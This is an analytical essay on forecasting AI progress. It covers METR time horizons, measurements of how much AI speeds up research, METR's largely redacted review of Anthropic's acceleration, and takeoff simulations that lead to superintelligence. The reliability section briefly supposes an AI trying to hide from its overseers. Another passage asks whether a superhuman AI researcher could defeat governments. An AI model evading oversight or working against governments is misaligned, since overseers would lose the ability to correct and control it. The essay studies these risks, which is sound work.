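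*METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, instead expected the doubling time to return from about 3.5 months to seven during 2026 or 2027. It argued that developers had been multiplying a small reinforcement-learning budget and could not keep doing so once it took up a large share of their computing power. But the best measured horizon rose from 5.3 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview in about five months, so the slowdown had probably not begun by the spring of 2026.

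### When could AI do a month's work?

If the horizon is now H and doubles every T months, the wait until it reaches a target length L is

wait = T × log₂(L / H)

*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) counts a working month as 167 hours and a working year as 2,000. A 16-hour horizon must grow by a factor of 167 / 16 = 10.4 to reach a working month, which is 3.4 doublings. That takes 24 months if the horizon doubles every seven months, and 14 months if it doubles every four. The table counts from the spring of 2026 and uses Naam's figure of 4 hours for Mythos Preview's 80% horizon.

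| Target | Doublings needed | If the horizon doubles every 4 months | If it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-month task, 50% success | 3.4 | Mid-2027 | Spring 2028 |
| One-month task, 80% success | 5.4 | Early 2028 | Mid-2029 |
| One-year task, 50% success | 7.0 | Summer 2028 | Spring 2030 |

Whitfill and colleagues extended the old trend, a doubling every seven months, and got 2029 for the one-month task at 50% success. The same doubling time now gives 2028 because the models of early 2026 were already ahead of that trend. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to speed up its own development, which would make even the dates in the four-month column too late.

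### Clean tasks and messy work

A one-month horizon on METR's tasks would not mean that an AI could do any job for a month. Witkin quotes METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real work. A program can score every task, none involves cooperating or competing with others, and few penalize mistakes or require careful use of a scarce resource. He also objects that METR timed a very small and unrepresentative group of people. METR says its testers were new to each problem, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need a tenth of the time.

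Naam calculates from AI companies' internal data that the 80% horizon on real tasks is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous or impossible requests. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives a horizon 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. A factor of 33 is five doublings, which would delay a forecast by 20 months if horizons double every four months and by almost three years if they double every seven. The delay would stay constant if the factor did, but Naam argues that the factor is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October 2026.

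The same company's figures look quite different at lower success rates. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents' estimated success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. The agents did better in October on the longer tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the length of task they could handle at that level of success more than doubled in seven months, at least as fast as METR's original trend.

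One possible explanation is that the agents often fail at some kinds of work even when the tasks are short. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. A few persistent weaknesses like that can keep the 80% horizon short while the 50% horizon keeps growing.

METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, tried to include messier work by adding much longer and more open-ended tasks. Exponential growth continued on the tasks a computer can check. Progress on judgement is harder to quantify. Newsroom America reports that when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff rated the best results "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, but still found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

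METR has also tried measuring AI ability in dollars. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which spending on AI produces the same improvement as spending on human labour. Below that budget, AI is better value. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial on the NanoGPT speedrun, where people spend roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Six models had horizons between zero and $3,300, and the best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%. The test was hard because people had already improved the starting program 77 times, but it is closer to real research than a task with a known solution.

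Messiness protects some parts of society more than others. The benchmark trend may be a fair guide to AI's hacking ability, because an attempt to break into a computer either works or fails, much like a METR task. It may be a poor guide to messier tasks, such as winning over a government.

### Success half the time

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist and AI critic Marcus calls a 50% success rate a low bar and says the main problem with current AI is reliability. He notes that METR's tasks would still be hard enough to test the newest models if METR required 80% or 95% success.

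METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so it expects horizons at higher reliability levels to follow the same trend. It can't confirm this at 99%, because measuring that horizon would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could skew the result. If the odds of success halve with each doubling of task length, as in the earlier example, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes. Readers of *METR Time Horizons* noticed that Claude Opus 4.6 jumped above the trend at 50% but was roughly on it at 80%, so some of that jump was probably noise.

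A small error rate adds up when a model has to get every step right. A model that gets 97% of steps right has an 86% chance of getting five in a row right, if its errors are independent.

How reliable an AI needs to be depends on the consequences of failure. An AI trying to hide from its overseers might get only one chance, while one looking for a way into a network can often try again. Five independent attempts with a 50% chance each will succeed at least once 97% of the time, but real attempts are not fully independent. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third, so trying again would have helped only with the rest.

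### Which horizon would be enough?

No task length clearly marks human-level AI. Second Thoughts argues that people misread METR's 2025 study as a forecast that AI could replace most workers within five years. It argues that the study offers little evidence about when AI could do that, and even some evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. METR agrees that an AI with an eight-hour time horizon could not automate all jobs, since most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and goals that no program can score.

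A forecaster can still pick a range of horizons that might be enough and calculate how much the choice changes the date. One month and one year are 3.6 doublings apart, which separates the dates by 14 months if the horizon doubles every four months, and by 25 months if it doubles every seven. *METR Time Horizons* guesses that a horizon of about six months would let AI companies do research twice as fast. If so, the trend would become unreliable before it reached the longer horizons, because the AI systems being measured would be changing its slope.

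## Studies of how much AI speeds up AI research

If AI shortens the doubling times, a forecast that extends a steady trend will predict too late a date. A gap of four orders of magnitude takes 44 months to close when effective compute grows 12-fold a year. If progress is twice as fast (on a logarithmic scale), the gap closes in 22 months, or sooner if the speed-up keeps growing. Only new help from AI has this effect, because programmers were using AI tools before 2024 and the trends that forecasters extend already include some of the benefit.

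Researchers have tried to measure the speed-up using controlled trials, counts of code, surveys and, in one case, a company's internal records. Most of these methods measure how much AI helps people with their work, not how much faster AI itself improves.

### Trials with and without AI

In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers and randomly chose which of their tasks they could use AI for. The developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI, yet they believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

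METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a possible reason. When an AI agent did a few of the same tasks alone, its code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed manual review, so someone would have had to fix it. Many of the developers also had little practice with AI tools. Today's models are far better, so the 19% figure is out of date, but the trial is still good evidence that people can be wrong about whether AI helps them at all.

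METR then started a larger trial, with about 40 developers according to its *November 2025 progress report* (2025). METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) discusses a selection problem in this trial. Many developers by then disliked working without AI, so those keenest to use it had a reason not to join, and those who joined had a reason to withhold the tasks on which they most wanted AI.

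Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them but doesn't help with the rest. AI would save 25% of the developer's time. If the developer excludes four of the tasks AI speeds up from the trial, the measured saving drops to 8%. This bias gets worse as AI becomes more useful, and METR decided to change the design of its experiments.

METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding that project maintainers would reject roughly half of recent AI agents' code changes that had passed a popular benchmark's tests.

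### What eight times as much code implies

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers each added eight times as much finished code to the shared program per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic warns that the true productivity gain is almost certainly smaller, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out the true gain in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* (2026). He assumed that a researcher's output depends on code and on everything else, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues. In the simplest version of his model, if code output rises by a factor M and nothing else changes, uplift is

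U = M^β

where β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before they had AI. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, uplift is the square root of 8, or 2.8.

This version assumes that researchers still spend half their time coding. They might instead code less, because other work now holds them up, or more, because coding has become so productive. Kwa found that such a shift hardly changes the answer, provided researchers divide their time sensibly.

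| Coding speed with AI | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

In each row, researchers produce eight times as much code. Those who code 23 times as fast must have moved most of their time to other work, which AI doesn't help with in this model, and that roughly cancels out the benefit of coding faster.

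The result depends much more on β. Kwa chose 0.5 because the people he asked found it reasonable, and he says he is quite unsure of it. The formula would give 1.9 if researchers had spent 30% of their time coding, and 4.3 if they had spent 70%.

The code may also be less valuable than it used to be. If AI mostly speeds up unimportant code, Kwa's estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI also tends to use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines when they had AI, though the data are consistent with anything from 1.2 to 2.6. Correcting for this as well lowers the estimated uplift to about 2.

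Kwa's own central estimate of uplift is 2.5. His colleague Nate Rush thinks the real increase in useful code could be about 2.5-fold instead of eightfold, which would make uplift only 1.6. On the other hand, the calculation assumes that AI helps only with code. If it also made the rest of the work 1.3 times as fast, the simple formula would give 3.2.

### What workers report

METR surveyed 349 technical workers in 2026. The median respondent thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, and METR gives reasons to suspect that this is too high.

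Speedups are hard to measure partly because people do different tasks once they have AI. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build a chart of a project's progress in half an hour that would have taken ten hours by hand. AI made the task 20 times as fast, but the researcher would never have spent ten hours on it. If the chart is worth as much as an hour of ordinary work, AI only doubled the value of that half hour. METR therefore distinguishes uplift on the tasks people used to do, uplift on the tasks they do now, and the increase in the value of their work. Survey respondents may have any of these in mind.

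Anthropic's employees report much larger gains. In an internal survey in March 2026, the median respondent reported a fourfold increase in output. By October, employees voting with emoji in informal Slack polls reported an average increase of about 12-fold with the company's most capable internal model. According to The Indian Express, that was double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

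According to *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, the fourfold figure would mean that Anthropic was indifferent between having its AI and having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. The essay considers this very unlikely. Another outside estimate, made in *My picture of the present in AI* before Mythos was announced, was that AI made research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast in early 2026, up from 1.4 at the start of the year.

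### Why faster researchers don't speed up progress as much

A researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour instead of a day still has to wait for the chips to run it. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research suggests, as Kwa reports, that the speed of research is roughly proportional to

labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

If compute stays the same, this formula converts researcher uplift into faster research as follows.

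| Researcher uplift | Speed of research |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 2.5 times | 1.7 times |
| 3.5 times | 2 times |
| 12 times | 3.9 times |

The exponents are a guess, but with almost any reasonable values, research speed would increase by less than researchers' productivity. Compute is also growing. Kwa calculates that if researchers became 3.5 times as productive while compute grew eightfold, research would go 5.1 times as fast, with AI assistance contributing only a factor of two.

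Faster research, in turn, speeds up only the part of AI progress that comes from efficiency. Suppose training compute grows 4-fold a year and efficiency 3-fold, so that effective compute grows 12-fold. For progress to go twice as fast, effective compute must grow 144-fold a year. If training compute keeps growing 4-fold, efficiency must grow 36-fold, so researchers must improve it 3.3 times as fast as before. If the 12-fold growth came instead from 2-fold growth in compute and 6-fold growth in efficiency, they would have to improve it 2.4 times as fast.

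According to Greenblatt's formula, AI would have to make researchers five to nine times as productive to achieve that on its own. The 12-fold poll result is slightly less absurd than it sounds, because under the same formula a true 12-fold uplift would make progress two or three times as fast.

### METR's investigation inside Anthropic

For most of 2026, nobody outside the leading companies could observe the overall pace directly. METR got the chance between August 12 and October 29, when the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff examined Anthropic's internal data. They held about 15 interviews and, according to extracts quoted by Mowshowitz, studied benchmark scores, training compute, headcount, code output, spending on AI agents and records of how efficiently the company trains its models. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that they did not ask to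 try the unreleased models.

METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that AECI contains more coding and agentic tasks than Epoch AI's index, which depends more on mathematics. If so, AECI may better indicate whether AI can speed up its own development.

METR dated each model by when most Anthropic employees could first use it, which let METR include models that the public had never seen. Three of these finished training between July and October 2026. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

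The unreleased models made a real difference to this result. Mowshowitz writes that with only the public models, one could argue that Anthropic had made a single jump with Mythos and otherwise improved at its old pace. The unreleased models make a lasting change in pace more likely. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that they are also why METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had published with its model Haiku 5.5.

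Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though they would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. If the faster pace held steady, the 44-month wait from the earlier example would shrink to 34 months at 1.3 times the old pace and 15 months at three times.

METR is confident that training compute did not cause the acceleration, because Anthropic was not scaling it up any faster than before. That leaves better methods, more staff and AI assistance as possible causes. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's overall pace doubled, this would mean that it would have risen by about 20% without AI.

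The 80% figure is a much weaker finding than the acceleration itself. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI, and that one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. Another told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now try far more ideas. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since. Progress can also speed up for reasons other than AI's help with research, as Epoch AI found when it traced the earlier acceleration across the industry to reasoning models.

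METR also looked for bottlenecks at Anthropic and found no sign that a shortage of better algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this finding because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

### The missing evidence

METR wrote a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from it and removed a great deal. In the public version, METR states that the removed material included most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence could be interpreted in more than one way.

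According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR could not publish its estimates of algorithmic progress, some key intermediate measures, or the details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Outsiders would need these to check how much AI contributed. For example, if they knew how fast training efficiency had improved, they could test whether it had risen by the factor of 2.4 to 3.3 that a doubling seems to require.

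Readers can still check METR's analysis of benchmark scores, which it published. METR also had the right to tell readers where its conclusions depended on hidden evidence. But readers have to take METR's word for most of the rest.

METR took no payment from Anthropic, although it received free use of Anthropic's models. It disclosed that one member of its team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledges that criticising redactions could lose it access to companies in the future. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between improving capabilities and safety work. METR had not yet reached any conclusion about it.

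### How far off the estimate could be

The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choices METR made in its analysis, which affect the estimate more. With different assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranges from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

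The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from every developer. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggests that the index may have understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later improvement look too large, or that other companies may have tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks.

A slow start would have a similar effect. METR thinks Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025. Suppose Anthropic would normally have gained 12 points a year on some index, but gained only 10 and then sped up to 19. It would be improving 1.9 times as fast as before but only 1.6 times as fast as normal. Some of the acceleration would then be Anthropic catching up with its competitors, which is no reason to expect the whole field to speed up by the same factor.

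AECI also favours tasks that a computer can check. Even after an experiment gives a clear result, a researcher may face the harder problem of deciding what to try next, and METR says it is uncertain how far the acceleration extends to such work. If it doesn't extend far, AI could become very good at engineering much sooner than at directing research, and might not become able to persuade or outwit people any earlier than it otherwise would.

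The estimate may also be too low. The opening of METR's report, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German, mentions signs that some growth rates had recently risen again. AECI has also sometimes grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects. And the benchmarks may no longer measure everything the best models can do, because scores are approaching the maximum.

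Most METR staff on the project reached their judgement of "about twice" with all this in mind, and partly from evidence that outsiders can't see, so it deserves more weight than the benchmark figure alone. METR had also started out sceptical, because improvements get harder to find and depend on more compute. It would have expected a clear acceleration only if some other input had grown remarkably. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Several forecasters moved their dates forward after the report.

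### Anthropic's account

Anthropic's public statements had been more cautious. In April 2026 it wrote that AI was still well short of doubling the pace of its progress. In its August risk report, it described research as significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. According to Benzinga (2026), it was less confident of this than before because models had begun scoring too close to the maximum on its most concrete tests for further gains to show.

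METR also read a private version of the August report. Brinsa writes that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded the public report understated the acceleration overall.

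The difference between slightly under two and slightly over two is well within the uncertainty, but Anthropic uses a doubling as a threshold in judging the risk from automated research. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but thinks they may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Cotra, who now works at METR, thinks the evidence shows that Anthropic has passed the point its policy calls "dramatic acceleration". In May, METR (2026) had already found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

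McCandlish, who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints his statement, in which he accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defends them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. That concern is reasonable if the details are as useful as he thinks, but it also means that the best evidence about the risk is the least likely to become public. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

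AI currently speeds up research at Anthropic mainly by assisting people. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon. As long as people choose the experiments and interpret the results, their time limits how much AI can speed up research.

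## Simulations in which AI speeds up its own development

Forecasters account for AI doing more of the research as it improves by writing equations for how each month's AI affects the next month's research. A computer then works through the equations one month at a time. Nobody knows the right values for the constants, so forecasters run many simulations with different guesses and use the spread of results as their forecast.

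### The feedback loop

Most of these simulations use an equation for algorithmic efficiency, S, much like the one in Whitfill and colleagues' study of a compute slowdown:

dS/dt = R × S^(1−β)

R is research effort, and β again measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. Research effort depends on labour L and on the compute available for experiments, C:

R = L^α × C^ζ

The constants α and ζ measure how much extra labour and compute help. If α is 0.5, four times as much labour only doubles research effort, because researchers duplicate one another's work and wait for the same chips.

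Now suppose that AI does all the labour, running on a fixed stock of chips, and that the compute needed to run a model falls as fast as the compute needed to train one. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can support twice as much AI labour, so L grows in proportion to S. The growth rate of efficiency is then proportional to S^(α−β), and each doubling takes 2^(β−α) times as long as the one before.

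If α is 0.6 and β is 0.4, each doubling of efficiency takes 13% less time than the last. If the first takes six months, all the later ones fit into the following three and a half years, and efficiency in the model becomes infinite. Physical limits would eventually stop the growth. Forecasters call this acceleration a software intelligence explosion because it needs no new chips. If β is 0.8 instead, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last, though progress can still be fast if companies keep adding chips.

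Naam estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026) that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In these equations, that roughly means an α/β between 0.1 and 0.2. A 10% improvement in AI would then lead to a further 1% or 2% improvement, followed by a much smaller one, and the whole series would make the original gain only 11% to 25% larger.

METR's later investigation of Anthropic suggested that AI was already speeding up progress by far more than that. This doesn't refute Naam, because a loop can be weak even if AI helps a great deal today. Whether an explosion happens depends on how much more AI helps after each further improvement.

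### The stages of the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project published the most detailed of these simulations in December 2025. It divides AI research into coding and research taste and runs through three stages.

In the first stage, AI automates coding. As effective compute grows, AI can do a growing share of coding tasks, and the tasks it can't do increasingly hold up the rest. If AI did half the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, coding would go twice as fast, and if AI did 90%, it would go ten times as fast. The stage ends with an Automated Coder. Faster coding then lets the company run more experiments, but with diminishing returns. By default, four times as much coding labour counts as only twice as much.

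In the second stage, AI automates research taste, which determines how much a company learns from each experiment. The forecasters assumed that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile gets 3.7 times as much value from an experiment as the median researcher. As effective compute grows, AI moves up through the human range and replaces the researchers it overtakes. It becomes a Superhuman AI Researcher when it matches the best human researchers.

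In the third stage, AI improves beyond any human researcher. The model's fastest simulations have a "taste-only singularity", in which better taste makes each doubling of AI's contribution to research faster than the last, even without new chips or better coding. The AI Futures Project reports that this happened in 38% of simulations with Eli Lifland's estimates of the constants. With his median values, each doubling took 20% longer than the one before if only taste improved. Many of the simulations without a singularity still reached superintelligence within a few years, because the company kept adding compute.

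Forecasters call the period after AI automates its own research a takeoff. In December 2025 Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow an Automated Coder within a year, and a 60% chance that it would within three. People may disagree about whether a Superhuman AI Researcher could defeat governments or only a superintelligence could. That disagreement would change their dates by less than a year if the takeoff lasts under a year, but could change them by most of a decade if it lasts ten years.

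### Three ways to place the coding milestone

Predicting when the Automated Coder will arrive requires an estimate of how much effective compute it takes. The model's original version relied on a guess at the time horizon that would be enough. Early in 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, cut his estimate of the required 80% horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The cut removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months if the horizon doubles every four months.

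In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues added two other methods. One uses revenue, which had grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points gained by the leading company's models. A forecaster guesses a company's revenue when it first automates coding, and extends the trend to that revenue. But revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much compute the company sets aside for customers.

The forecasters prefer the other method, which uses coding uplift. An uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help at all, so they assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially. If uplift is now U, the milestone is M, and uplift minus one doubles every T months, then

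wait = T × log₂((M − 1) / (U − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates in August were an uplift of 2, a milestone of 20 and a doubling time of 5 months. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

| Assumptions | Doublings | Wait | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 4.2 | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 months | November 2027 |
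| Doubling time of 8 months | 4.2 | 34 months | June 2029 |
| Milestone at an uplift of 32 | 5.0 | 25 months | September 2028 |
| Current uplift of 1.5 | 5.2 | 26 months | October 2028 |
| Current uplift of 4 | 2.7 | 13 months | September 2027 |

Raising the milestone from 20 to 32 adds less than four months to the forecast, so full automation doesn't need a precise definition. The forecast is far more sensitive to the doubling time, which is hard to measure. In surveys of Anthropic's employees, the reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus one doubled about every two months. Mythos Preview was ahead of the company's longer trend, and correcting for that gives a doubling time of 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought progress was slower.

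If employees always exaggerate uplift minus one by the same factor, the doubling time is still right, but the estimate of current uplift is too high and the forecast date is too early. Kokotajlo had allowed for this by starting from 2 instead of the survey's 4.

He was struck that time horizon, uplift and revenue all gave about the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. This is weaker confirmation than three independent measurements would be, because he had guessed important inputs to all three, though without first calculating what dates they would produce.

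### A curve that reaches infinity

The pseudonymous blogger titotal wrote the best-known criticism of the simulations behind *AI 2027*. It concerned an older model, particularly its "superexponential" option, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, the next takes 3.6 and the one after that 3.2. Even infinitely many doublings would take a total of 40 months.

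This makes the starting point matter surprisingly little. If automating coding requires a horizon of one working month, an AI that starts at one hour gets there in 22 months on this curve, or in 30 months if every doubling takes four months. Starting from one second instead would add almost four years to the steady trend but only 13 months to the superexponential curve. On this curve, even an AI that could barely do anything would therefore automate coding fairly soon. titotal argued that the forecasters gave no convincing theoretical justification for the curve and that it fitted the historical data poorly.

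The forecasters use such a curve because they expect AI to eventually outperform people on tasks of every length. Its time horizon will then be infinite, which a steady exponential never reaches. That is a reasonable argument that the trend must eventually bend upwards, but it doesn't establish whether this will happen before or after coding is automated, which forecasters need to know.

The December 2025 model kept the superexponential option, and the choice of curve still had a large effect. With a steady exponential, Kokotajlo's date for the Automated Coder moved five years later, to 2034. If he also used the faster doubling time of recent years, about four months, the date moved back to 2030. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), the constant that controls how much the curve bends could alone move the date from 2028 to 2049.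 This sensitivity was one reason the forecasters adopted the uplift method, which depends much less on the shape of the curve.

### Five years later, then several years earlier

The December model also predicted much later dates than its predecessor. With Lifland's median values, the predicted arrival of a superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone than an Automated Coder, moved from January 2027 to December 2031.

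About two years of that difference came from lowering the estimated effect of early AI assistance. The older model left out diminishing returns, so a permanent doubling of research speed made efficiency grow twice as fast forever. It also had a bug that exaggerated how much AI would help before it could fully automate coding. The forecasters attributed roughly one more year to each of three other changes: they expected compute and staff to grow more slowly, included experiment compute for the first time, and revised their estimates of other constants, mostly those for the time horizon.

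New evidence then moved the forecasts earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR's new task set and newer models had shown faster progress, so Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his from 5.5 to 4.5. Their August update changed little. Kokotajlo then gave a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher, a harder milestone, would arrive before 2029.

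In November, after METR's report on Anthropic, all the forecasters decided that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development.

### The 1.7-fold speed-up

Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, based on METR's estimates that progress at Anthropic had become twice as fast and that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If AI supplied 80% of the added speed, Anthropic would have progressed 1.2 times as fast as before without it, and 2 / 1.2 is about 1.7. Dividing the acceleration on a logarithmic scale instead gives 2^0.8, which also rounds to 1.7.

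At the ends of METR's range, 1.3 and 3, the same 80% share would make AI's contribution a factor of 1.2 or 2.1.

In August, even under Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, the chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November had been less than 4%. His median for coding uplift was 2, and a rough calculation suggests that this is too small to produce such a speed-up. Even if the productivity of all research labour doubled, research would be only 1.5 times as fast by Ryan Greenblatt's formula. If training compute grows 4-fold a year and efficiency 3-fold, overall progress would then be only 1.2 times as fast.

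Researchers would have to be 5.6 times as productive to produce a 1.7-fold speed-up, or 3.4 times as productive if training compute grows 2-fold and efficiency grows 6-fold. Under Kokotajlo's median estimates, coding uplift is only about 2.5 by November. Either AI was helping researchers more than he thought, or their extra productivity sped up progress more than the forecasters assumed in their model, or METR's estimate was too high. The forecasters considered several ways their model might have been wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

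They also tried several quicker methods of forecasting a Superhuman AI Researcher.

| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of progress to the research taste required | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that employees report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
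| Tom Davidson's "toy model" of a software explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of them depend on data from Anthropic and some rely on reports from the same employees. The Davidson forecast also assumes that a software explosion will happen, which is much of what the forecasters and their critics disagree about.

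The last method is the most questionable. A 1.7-fold speed-up was very unlikely under the model, so the simulations that match it are a small and unusual group, with constants that make AI helpful early. The same constants make many of them accelerate rapidly later. If the true speed-up is 1.2, the method has selected the wrong simulations. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted date moved later, because the remaining simulations rose more slowly.

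Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, finds that simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. In a simplified case, progress is twice as fast as before, so a year's worth takes six months. If the next year's worth takes three months, the one after that six weeks, and so on, any amount of progress would take less than 12 months. But if the pace stays doubled, 12 months would produce only two years' worth of progress.

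Mowshowitz also expects faster progress, but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic of intelligence explosions who thought METR's redacted report was "missing too much". That is a fair objection to moving a forecast by a year or more based on one company's results.

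### Can AI researchers run out of chips?

A company with a million automated researchers would still need compute to test their ideas. If it has no more chips than before, most of those researchers may spend their time waiting to run experiments. How much this would limit progress depends on how well labour can substitute for compute.

Suppose research output X combines labour and experiment compute equally:

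X = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

If ρ is negative, output has a ceiling however much labour the company adds. If L and C both start at 1, unlimited labour only doubles output when ρ is −1, but raises it almost 90-fold when ρ is −0.155, which is close to the AI Futures Project's median estimate. When ρ is zero, there is no ceiling.

No company has ever had unlimited coding labour, so nobody has measured how much it would speed up research. The forecasters' 90% interval for the speedup runs from 2-fold to 201-fold. Full automation of coding would help only modestly at the low end, but at the high end AI could do decades of ordinary research in a few months.

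Better judgement could partly overcome a shortage of chips. A researcher who chooses experiments that are twice as informative gets the same knowledge from half the compute, so research taste is the main driver of an explosion in the AI Futures Model. Lifland also expects companies with abundant AI labour to turn to problems that need fewer experiments, which the model leaves out. Companies could also divert chips from customers to research, though they would lose revenue.

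Existing data give little idea of how far judgement can improve. Nobody has observed a researcher better than the best human, so the convenient assumption that each step beyond that level brings the same proportional gain as a step within the human range is untested. In August Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on research-taste tasks with checkable answers. This is better evidence than earlier guesses, but the choice of a company's research direction can't be checked in the same way.

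Retraining also takes time. An automated researcher that discovers a better training method doesn't immediately become more capable, because the company first has to use that method to train a new model. If training takes two months, the company can complete at most six rounds a year, however quickly its researchers work. Until August 2026 the AI Futures Model left out this delay. Including it made very fast takeoffs less likely. Smaller training runs could shorten the delay, and some improvements to the software around a model need no retraining.

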